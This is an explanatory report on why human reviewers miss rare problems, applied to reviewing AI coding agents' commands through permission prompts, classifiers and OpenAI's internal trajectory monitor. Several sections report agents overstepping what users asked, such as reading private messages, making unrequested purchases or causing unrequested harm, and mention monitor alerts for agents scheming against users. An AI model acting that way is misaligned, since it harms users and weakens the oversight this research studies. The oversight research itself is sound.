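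The clearest comparison concerns opacities, which are shadows that may be tumours or infections. CT scans showed that 139 of the patients had opacities that were also visible on their X-rays. The radiologists' figures are averages per reader.

| | High-recall setting | High-precision setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone: opacities found, of 139 | 135 | 129 |
| AI alone: false alarms, of 236 | 144 | 107 |
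| Radiologists before AI: opacities found | 123.3 | 122.2 |
| Radiologists with AI: opacities found | 127.8 | 126.7 |
| Radiologists before AI: false alarms | 106.7 | 96.5 |
| Radiologists with AI: false alarms | 112.7 | 100.7 |

The paper concludes that the high-precision setting led to fewer false alarms without a significant loss of sensitivity. But the choice of threshold mattered very little, because most of the difference in false alarms existed before the radiologists saw the AI's marks. They found 4.5 more opacities with either setting than in their unaided readings from the same session, and added 6.0 false alarms with the high-recall setting and 4.2 with the high-precision one.

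The high-recall setting found six more opacities, but this didn't help the radiologists find more. It found 135 opacities and they reported about 128, so they must have rejected at least seven of its correct marks on average. The extra opacities were probably faint ones that looked doubtful to the radiologists too. If the commands that are hard for the engineer's tool to classify are also hard for her to judge, she could also miss many of the extra bad commands flagged at the lenient setting. But she has more to gain, because her tool's recall rises from 46% to 95%, while the X-ray tool's rose only from 93% to 97%.

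### Which false alarms are easy to reject?

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied four radiologists who reviewed marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers, roughly 84%, but its false-alarm rate was 28.5% against their 15.5%. The reviewers' final decisions were worse when the AI had read first. At a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, they would have recalled 208 women per 1,000 instead of 168 and caught 85.2% of cancers instead of 90.7%.

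The reviewers were more likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI than if it came from a person, and they corrected more errors when they knew which of the two had done the reading. They rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. A mass is harder to dismiss by looking at it, so false marks on masses often led to unnecessary recalls.

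The reviewers also rejected 13 correct AI marks on cancers, but no correct marks by human first readers. For six of the AI marks, they didn't know that an AI had made them, so distrust of AI can't explain all the rejections. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to them. As with the faint opacities, a correct flag helped little when the reviewer couldn't see why it was correct.

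### Rare targets and hidden answers

Apart from the cancer tests, the studies that compared thresholds involved much more common targets than the software company would have, and their tools were much more precise than the company's would be at its lenient setting.

| | How common were real targets? | Precision of the high-recall tool | What did a check involve? | Was the truth visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
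| Xu and colleagues | One or more faces at a time in most footage | At least 83% | A look and two clicks | Usually |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 7 of 20 emails | 38% | Reading an email | Yes |
| Knocton and colleagues | Half of the images | 79% | Looking at the marked area | Not always |
| Tomiyama and colleagues | Opacities in 37% of patients | 48% | Looking at the X-ray again | Not always |
| The engineer's lenient queue | 1 in 1,000 outputs | About 1% | Two minutes of reading | Not always |

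High recall had its clearest advantage where people could reject a false alarm quickly and correctly. The engineer will be able to do that with some false flags, such as one on a command that only prints the date. But she may be unable to tell from a deletion command whether the directory holds the only copy of a customer's records. If she has to ask a colleague or search the backups, dismissing each false flag takes far more work than two clicks. If she guesses instead, she may never learn that she was wrong.

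Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to these conditions because its 54,991 participants were having ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare. When an AI or a radiologist flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist. Among the recalled women, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist.

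Multiplying these figures shows that about 1% of the AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 0.5% of the flags from a single radiologist. The AI's flags were about as precise as those in the engineer's lenient queue, and the radiologists still found cancers among them. But they recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, even though the AI's flags were twice as likely to lead to a diagnosis. The radiologists may have dismissed the AI's flags too quickly, or they may have been good at recognising the false ones. The researchers plan to follow the women to see whether more cancers appear among those whose AI flags the radiologists dismissed.

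## Why do people miss more when real problems are rare?

Radiologists may dismiss a correct flag because they distrust the AI that made it, but people also miss rare problems when they work without a flagging tool. They miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare among the items they inspect, which is called the low-prevalence effect. They also miss more the longer they work on a task, which is called the vigilance decrement. Both are easy to confuse with the cry-wolf effect, because an engineer reviewing a long queue of mostly harmless commands faces false flags, rare problems and long hours at once.

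### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a target in images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The targets were no harder to see when they were rare, and the task had no alarm that people could have learned to distrust.

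When targets are rare, the main change is in people's criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where roughly half of the trials had targets with one where fewer did, usually 2–5%. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons they found. But it would take many unpublished null results to cancel out an effect this large.

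An ideal reviewer also wants more evidence when bad outputs are rare, so a higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. But low prevalence also shortens people's searches. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, gradually raised and lowered the share of trials with a target over 1,000 trials. As targets became rarer, people's criterion rose and they decided more quickly that there was no target. Their d′ and the time they took to report a target did not follow prevalence. In another experiment, where 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms and became very slow to declare a bag safe.

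Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two separate thresholds: the criterion for calling an object a target, and a quitting threshold, which determines how long a person searches before giving up. Eye-tracking studies support the effect on quitting. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare.

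These two changes would make the engineer miss a bad command in different ways. If her criterion is high, she reads the whole script, notices the line that deletes a customer's directory and decides it is probably fine. If she quits early, she accepts the script before reaching that line. Asking her to block anything doubtful would help only in the first case, because in the second she never sees the line.

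### Misses that people notice too late

Some misses have a simpler cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Trials with a target | Misses without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
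|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

After answering "no" so many times in a row, people often pressed the "no" key out of habit and realised a moment too late that they had seen the tool. Nearly all their corrections were of misses.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, even when people could correct themselves. With only ten people in the group, a real rise of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the data don't support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their answers.

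The experiment also shows how misleading an overall criterion can be. For the people without the key, the average hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. This looks like a pure change of criterion, and not an excessive one. If both errors were equally bad, an ideal searcher with the same d′ would have raised c by slightly more. Yet many of these misses were probably slips by people who already had all the evidence they needed. (The calculation is rough, because people raised only about six false alarms in total at the lowest prevalence.)

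Such slips should be less common in the engineer's work, because she spends two minutes on each command, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per image. But if she approved dozens of commands in a row with a single keystroke each, she could make the same mistake, and she might not be able to undo a command that had already run.

### Do trained professionals miss rare targets too?

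The evidence from professionals is mixed. A large radiology study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff, who cite the study, suggest that hasty answers are less likely in radiology, where people typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) also found that even novices didn't miss lesions more often when they were rare, though this may be because the task was fairly easy.

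Other studies did find the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. The evidence on radiologists comes from a study of breast screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far professionals and novices shifted their criterion.

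Some of the disagreement may be about what to measure. A reader whose criterion rises will miss more disease even if her sensitivity is unchanged, so a study that measures only sensitivity could find nothing wrong. The extra misses matter to the engineer's employer whether they come from a higher criterion or lower sensitivity.

Very few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, because people would have to do thousands of trials to see enough targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, got around this by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the 78 types of illegal item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for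 types that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference, but the engineer would also have less practice with rare problems. The result suggests that it matters how often each type of problem occurs, as well as how often problems occur overall. The engineer might be good at spotting dangerous deletions, which she sees every week, but miss a command that quietly turns off the backups, which she has never seen.

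### When people widen their idea of a problem

Rarity can also make people more willing to call something a problem. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call some of the purplish ones blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

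Whether people become more willing or less willing to report something as it gets rarer seems to depend largely on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment with a sudden drop in the share of blue dots, from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the analysis did the task both with and without feedback. They became less willing to call a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more willing when they weren't told.

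Lyu and colleagues suggest that people are trying to keep their behaviour steady, but that their information depends on whether they get feedback. With feedback, they can see that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Without it, they notice only that they keep answering "not blue", so they may suspect they have become too reluctant to say "blue" and say it more often.

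In visual search, withholding feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect, but doesn't clearly reverse it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who got feedback missed more when the T was rarer. The 98 who got none didn't reliably miss more, but raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger criterion shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial. They warn that such studies may exaggerate how much people miss in real jobs, where feedback is often slow or absent.

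Fleck and Mitroff's experiment seems to contradict this, because participants got no feedback and still missed far more of the rare targets. But the researchers had told them before each set of 200 trials whether targets would be common or rare. So the effect may depend on whether people know that targets are rare, and feedback is one way they find out.

If so, people should become more reluctant to flag something when they know that problems are rare and have a clear idea of what counts as one. They are more likely to widen their definition when problems become rarer without their knowledge, the definition is vague, and nobody tells them whether their answers are right. Someone who reviews a chatbot's answers for disrespect could easily be in this position. If a new version of the chatbot were more polite, she might start rejecting answers she would have accepted before. Her manager, seeing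 as many rejections as ever, could wrongly conclude that the chatbot hadn't improved.

The engineer will probably become more reluctant to block commands instead. She reads enough harmless ones to know that bad ones are rare, and colleagues soon complain if she blocks something harmless. Her training could add to this reluctance. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who started with feedback remained reluctant to report the rarer shape after the feedback stopped. An engineer who trained on labelled examples, most of them harmless, might likewise stay reluctant in a job where she seldom finds out whether she was right.

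### Why performance falls over time

The low-prevalence effect can appear early in a shift, whereas the vigilance decrement develops as the shift goes on. Researchers have disagreed since Mackworth's time about whether the decrement is caused by lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses of attention.

The traditional view is that sensitivity falls, meaning that people get worse at telling signals from noise when the signals are rare and unpredictable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) summarises vigilance research this way. But Caruso and colleagues cite 1960s experiments by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which signal frequency affected only the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a signal.

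That finding suggests that part of the vigilance decrement may be a low-prevalence effect that takes time to develop. Someone who starts a shift expecting frequent signals but sees almost none will gradually learn how rare they are and require more evidence before reporting one. Her hit rate will fall over the shift even if she is neither tired nor bored. If she had known the true frequency from the start, her hit rate might have been low throughout.

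The third explanation is that attention lapses. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time, and more often when a task was long, easy or monotonous. In one flight-simulator study, pilots thought more about unrelated matters when the automation did more of the flying and they did not interact with it, though they could have used the time to plan ahead. The 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues supports a combination of lapses and a stricter criterion.

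The engineer has an advantage over people in classic vigilance experiments, who had to catch brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research* points out that in medical screening, the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. The engineer can likewise reread a script if her mind wanders halfway through, provided she notices. Someone who watches an agent work in real time may not get a second chance. Low prevalence is a problem there too, as *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* found when people watched moving scenes for target events.

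Tiredness from lack of sleep is different from a decline in performance during a single task. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 military personnel who stayed awake for over 24 hours and repeatedly searched sonar images for threats on the sea floor. In three of the four sessions, software circled possible targets, but it missed some and raised some false alarms.

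With the software's help, people found about 79% of the main targets when rested, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. They were also faster when tired, averaging 73 minutes in the last session compared with 103 when rested. But their confidence became less closely related to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less, although its performance hadn't changed. If the engineer asks a colleague for help whenever she feels unsure, she may ask about the wrong commands when she is tired.

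The experiment doesn't show that the software protected people from fatigue, because nobody searched without it when tired. The software made no difference to the hit rate when people were rested. Practice may have offset some of the tiredness, and each session had only five main targets, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

### Precision is the reviewer's prevalence

The low-prevalence effect depends on how common bad outputs are among the items a person reviews. In the engineer's queue, that share is the tool's precision, about 1% at the lenient setting and 32% at the strict one. Even at the lenient setting, bad outputs are about ten times as common in her queue as among all outputs, but they are still rare enough for her to miss many of them.

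Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's miss rates give a rough estimate of the difference. People missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. The strict queue's prevalence of 32% lies between the two levels at which they missed 16% and 7%, so 10% is a reasonable guess for its miss rate. If the engineer missed 30% of the bad commands in the lenient queue and 10% in the strict one, she would catch about 66 of 95 and 42 of 46. She would catch a larger share of the bad commands in the strict queue, but more of them in total with the lenient setting.

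The smartphone game results suggest the opposite for unusual problems. Suppose one unusual type of command makes up 5% of all bad commands, and the tool flags it as readily as any other type. It would then account for about one in 1,900 items (0.05%) in the lenient queue and one in 63 (1.6%) in the strict one. The lenient queue's rate is well below the 0.15% at which players found only 27% of items, while the strict queue's rate is above the 1% at which they found 92%.

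| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged items that are bad | 1.1% | 32% |
| Share that are bad and of the unusual type | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| All bad commands caught by tool and engineer, using the 2005 miss rates | about 66% | about 42% |
| Unusual type caught by tool and engineer, using the game's detection rates | about 26% | about 43% |

So the strict setting could catch more of the unusual commands while catching fewer bad commands overall. But it would lose this advantage if the tool, like the engineer, were worse at recognising unusual commands, which seems likely. Both calculations also apply results from quick searches of images to a job with two minutes of reading per item. The 2005 experiment gave people feedback, which tends to make the low-prevalence effect larger, so the engineer might miss fewer bad commands than these figures suggest, particularly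 in the lenient queue.

The vigilance decrement depends more on how long an engineer works without a break. The company could divide the lenient queue's nearly 300 hours of reading among many engineers, so that nobody reviewed for more than an hour at a time. This would reduce the decrement, but only about 1% of each engineer's flags would be true. Planted cases would raise that share but add even more reading.

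## How well do people catch rare dangerous actions by AI agents?

Many software developers already review an even more lenient queue than the engineer's. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write code and run commands on a developer's computer. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Nothing separates the dangerous actions from the harmless ones first, so recall is close to 100% and precision is barely above the base rate.

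In the largest controlled experiment on such prompts, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People caught a far larger share in studies where bad actions were common, but those studies differed in other ways, so rarity may be only part of the reason.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

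Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic tried the same commands on auto mode, a classifier that blocks risky actions itself instead of asking the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
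| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, just six more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also missed more of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed the same.

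### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and thinks a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so rejecting 3% could even be too many.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to it. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, and plans that need changes are probably much more common than commands that need blocking, so even an attentive user would reject far more plans than commands.

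The 97% also excludes prompts users have chosen not to receive. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Like the security analysts who suppress whole groups of alerts, these users will never see some dangerous commands.

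Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

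### Did the testers see the danger?

Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers rejected, but not how many safe ones. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate their d′ or c. The same 13.6% hit rate could mean very different things:

| Safe prompts rejected, if the rate were | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 3%, as for all prompts in ordinary use | 0.78 | 1.49 |
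| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

In the first row, testers can tell dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but need very strong evidence before flagging one. In the last row, they can't tell them apart at all. Inattention could also produce this result. If one tester in seven read every prompt and never made a mistake, and the other six approved everything without reading it, the group would catch about 14% of the dangerous commands.

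People may miss dangerous actions partly because of the approval prompts. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), these prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it allows whatever code the script contains. If missing information is the problem, rest and warnings won't help much, because even an alert reviewer lacks the evidence she needs. This applies less to clearly dangerous commands, which is how Anthropic describes the ones in its experiment. But the company doesn't list them, so readers can't judge how clear the danger was.

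The testers also had little to lose. In the engineer's lenient queue, even an ideal reviewer would miss most of the bad commands if misses were no worse than wrong rejections. A tester with a coding task to finish in someone else's test environment may reasonably have treated a wrong approval as no worse than a needless interruption. Developers protecting their own files might do better, or they might do worse because nobody is evaluating them.

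Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result too, because it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. It had been more cautious in March 2026, when its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the classifier as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict that, because it measured how people typically respond to approval prompts, not how they do when they review carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier was better than constant approvals, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

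Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little certainty about how well people review.

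### Why did testers miss more after 50 prompts?

Tiredness may not be the explanation, because 50 prompts may not take long to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people in an experiment on everyday tasks spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt. At that speed, answering 50 prompts takes less than seven minutes, although Anthropic's testers may have spent much longer working between prompts.

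The testers may simply have learned that the prompts were safe. If a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the chance that the next command is dangerous at one in seven after five safe prompts and one in 52 after fifty. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would respond to that change by raising her criterion by about 1.07. If sensitivity stays the same, a rise of only about 0.69 is enough to lower the hit rate from 17% to 5%. So learning alone could cause the whole decline, even in a fully alert tester. Real testers probably knew from the start that most commands are safe, which would have left them less to learn.

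A small laboratory study suggests that such expectations can change quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that automatic checks caught in two, and had a mistake that the checks missed in the other two. When a missed mistake came straight after a caught one, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so the true difference could be much smaller.

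The same programmers fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, whereas tiredness would have lowered the rate. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, which taught them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Practice may also have helped. Anthropic's testers had no chance to learn a similar lesson, because each of them saw only one dangerous command.

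That design also allows for selection effects, because the testers who saw a dangerous command early and those who saw one after 50 prompts were different people. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so the late group may have contained more of them from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing was decided or how many testers were in each group. A fairer comparison would include only sessions that went past 50 prompts and randomly assign the dangerous command to appear early or late.

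People also become more willing to approve agents' work over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source software. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

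Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is not very convincing, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and the study did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, or if reviewers learned to ask them for simpler things, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers paid perfect attention.

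### A game full of threats

People did much better in a browser game where they approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
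| Lasting changes, such as adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

The command that players missed most often ran a script called "analyze", and they approved it 64.7% of the time. A log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Reading two or three more lines would have revealed the danger, so many of the players who approved the command probably didn't look.

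Unlike Anthropic's experiment, the game also provides some evidence on false alarms. In 45% of cases, players blocked a harmless command that cleared out old build files, much as the engineer might block the deletion of old test files. About 35% of players caught every threat, including some who blocked every command, but only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Wauters doesn't give an overall false-alarm rate, so d′ and c are unknown here too.

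The results of the two studies roughly fit the low-prevalence effect, although comparing them may not be a fair test of it. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would catch about 75% of threats when 34% of commands were threats, and about 17% when 2% were. The game's players caught about two-thirds, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%.

But the players knew that their job was to find threats. They lost points for mistakes, and the game froze for a few seconds after each error, so they knew at once that they were wrong. The testers had a coding task to do and no warning that a dangerous command might appear. The commands and the people also differed, since many players probably came from a technology forum that had discussed the game. Any of these differences could have raised the players' catch rate. A clean test would give similar people the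 same commands and instructions, and change only the share of commands that were dangerous.

Players' miss rates fell early in a run, then rose towards the end. An average run had only about ten decisions, so the late rise can't be the same effect as a decline that appears after 50 prompts. Wauters suggests players may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

### The same bad actions among fewer prompts

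Yan's experiment is a cleaner test, but only of cases where bad actions are common. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions, seven of which were bad. For another group of 44, a model automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions, so people saw only ten prompts, including all seven bad actions. This screening raised the precision of the prompts from 39% to 70% and kept their recall at 100%.

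| | All 18 actions shown | 10 actions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that were bad | 39% | 70% |
| Bad actions that people blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |

People with the more precise prompts blocked slightly fewer bad actions, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The theory predicts a lower criterion and more blocking when a larger share of prompts is bad. Participants may not have noticed the change in such a short session, since nobody told them which actions were bad. The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of moving from 1% to 32% precision, which the engineer's company is considering.

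For the group that saw everything, d′ works out at about 1.8 and c at about 0.7, so these people could tell the two kinds of action apart reasonably well but were reluctant to block. Some of that reluctance reflected personal preference, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. The group blocked about 68% of the other actions meant to be blocked.

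People can miss mistakes even when mistakes are common. In a laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, four of every six tasks contained a hidden mistake, and programmers fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. In 79% of the tasks where programmers missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent about six minutes on the tasks where they missed the mistake, compared with eleven where they found it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, but those who missed the mistake had little reason to keep looking.

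### A thousand alerts in five months

Developers of these agents also monitor how their own staff use them, with far stricter tools than a permission prompt. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an automated monitor had checked tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which safety and security staff reviewed. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious problems such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

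If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, which is about thirty times rarer than flags at the software company's strict setting. Reviewers received roughly seven alerts a day, so the volume is unlikely to have tired them. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences, so reviewers saw even fewer cases of an agent misbehaving in ordinary work.

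The monitor's precision and recall can't be calculated from these figures. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. This is mildly reassuring, but employees report only what they notice. An action that both the employee and the monitor missed would not appear in either count.

Because true cases are rare, even testing a monitor is hard. When Anthropic evaluated an early version of its auto mode classifier, it had 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents but only 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of those 52, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

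OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts at its highest severity level. Zero alerts in 20 million trajectories would mean, with 95% confidence, that such alerts occur in fewer than about one in 7 million. Agents could still be doing things that should trigger an alert more often than that, because the monitor may miss some of them. A reviewer waiting for these alerts would have gone five months without a real one, and couldn't have told whether the agents were behaving well or the monitor was missing something.

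## Where do the classic predictions fail for reviewers who see few true positives?

In most alarm experiments, people found out whether each alarm had been true. People who review AI outputs often don't, and most see few real problems, so the results may not apply to them.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that signal detection theory suits human review of AI outputs, because oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors. They apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. That problem is rare in research on alarms, where a gauge reading is clearly in or out of range.

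### Learning what a flag is worth

According to Wiczorek and Meyer, participants in alarm studies usually learn after each trial whether they or the alarm were right. A few studies give only a summary at the end, which is closer to many real jobs. In their own experiment, 80 students sorted products, half of which were faulty, into good and faulty. Everyone practised with an aid and got feedback, and then half of the students stopped getting feedback. With an aid whose d′ was 2.6, students who still got feedback reached a d′ of 2.5. The others reached 2.0, which was not significantly better than the 1.8 people managed alone.

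The engineer learns much less from her lenient queue than she did from that practice. If 1% of flags are true, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 flags in a row are all false alarms. So after nearly two hours of reading, a tool that finds 95% of all bad commands will usually look worthless. A tool that flagged commands at random would produce the same run 95% of the time, so the run is only weak evidence against the real tool. She would need about 300 false alarms in a row, or ten hours of reading, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of flags are true. In the strict queue, even ten false alarms in a row would be unusual, with a chance of about 2%.

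These figures hold only if she recognises every bad command. If she recognises only half of them, the chance that she finds nothing in 50 flags rises to 78%. This favours high precision, because she is likely to give up on the lenient tool before she sees it work.

But reviewers who can't recognise false alarms have less reason to lose trust in the tool. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the novices in their sonar study may have mistaken some of the software's false alarms for hits. The cry-wolf effect should therefore be strongest when false flags are obvious, and weaker when the commands are hard to judge. If the company knows the tool's precision, it could also tell the engineer.

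### Measuring whether reviewers still catch problems

A manager who wants to know the engineer's hit rate needs a set of commands known to be bad. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, the number required is:

n = 1.96² × hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ 0.10²

The estimate needs about 96 bad commands if the hit rate is near 50%, and about 52 if it is near 84%. The lenient queue contains 95 bad commands and takes nearly 300 hours to read, so the manager would get roughly one such estimate from the whole queue. If ten engineers shared the work, each would see fewer than ten bad commands.

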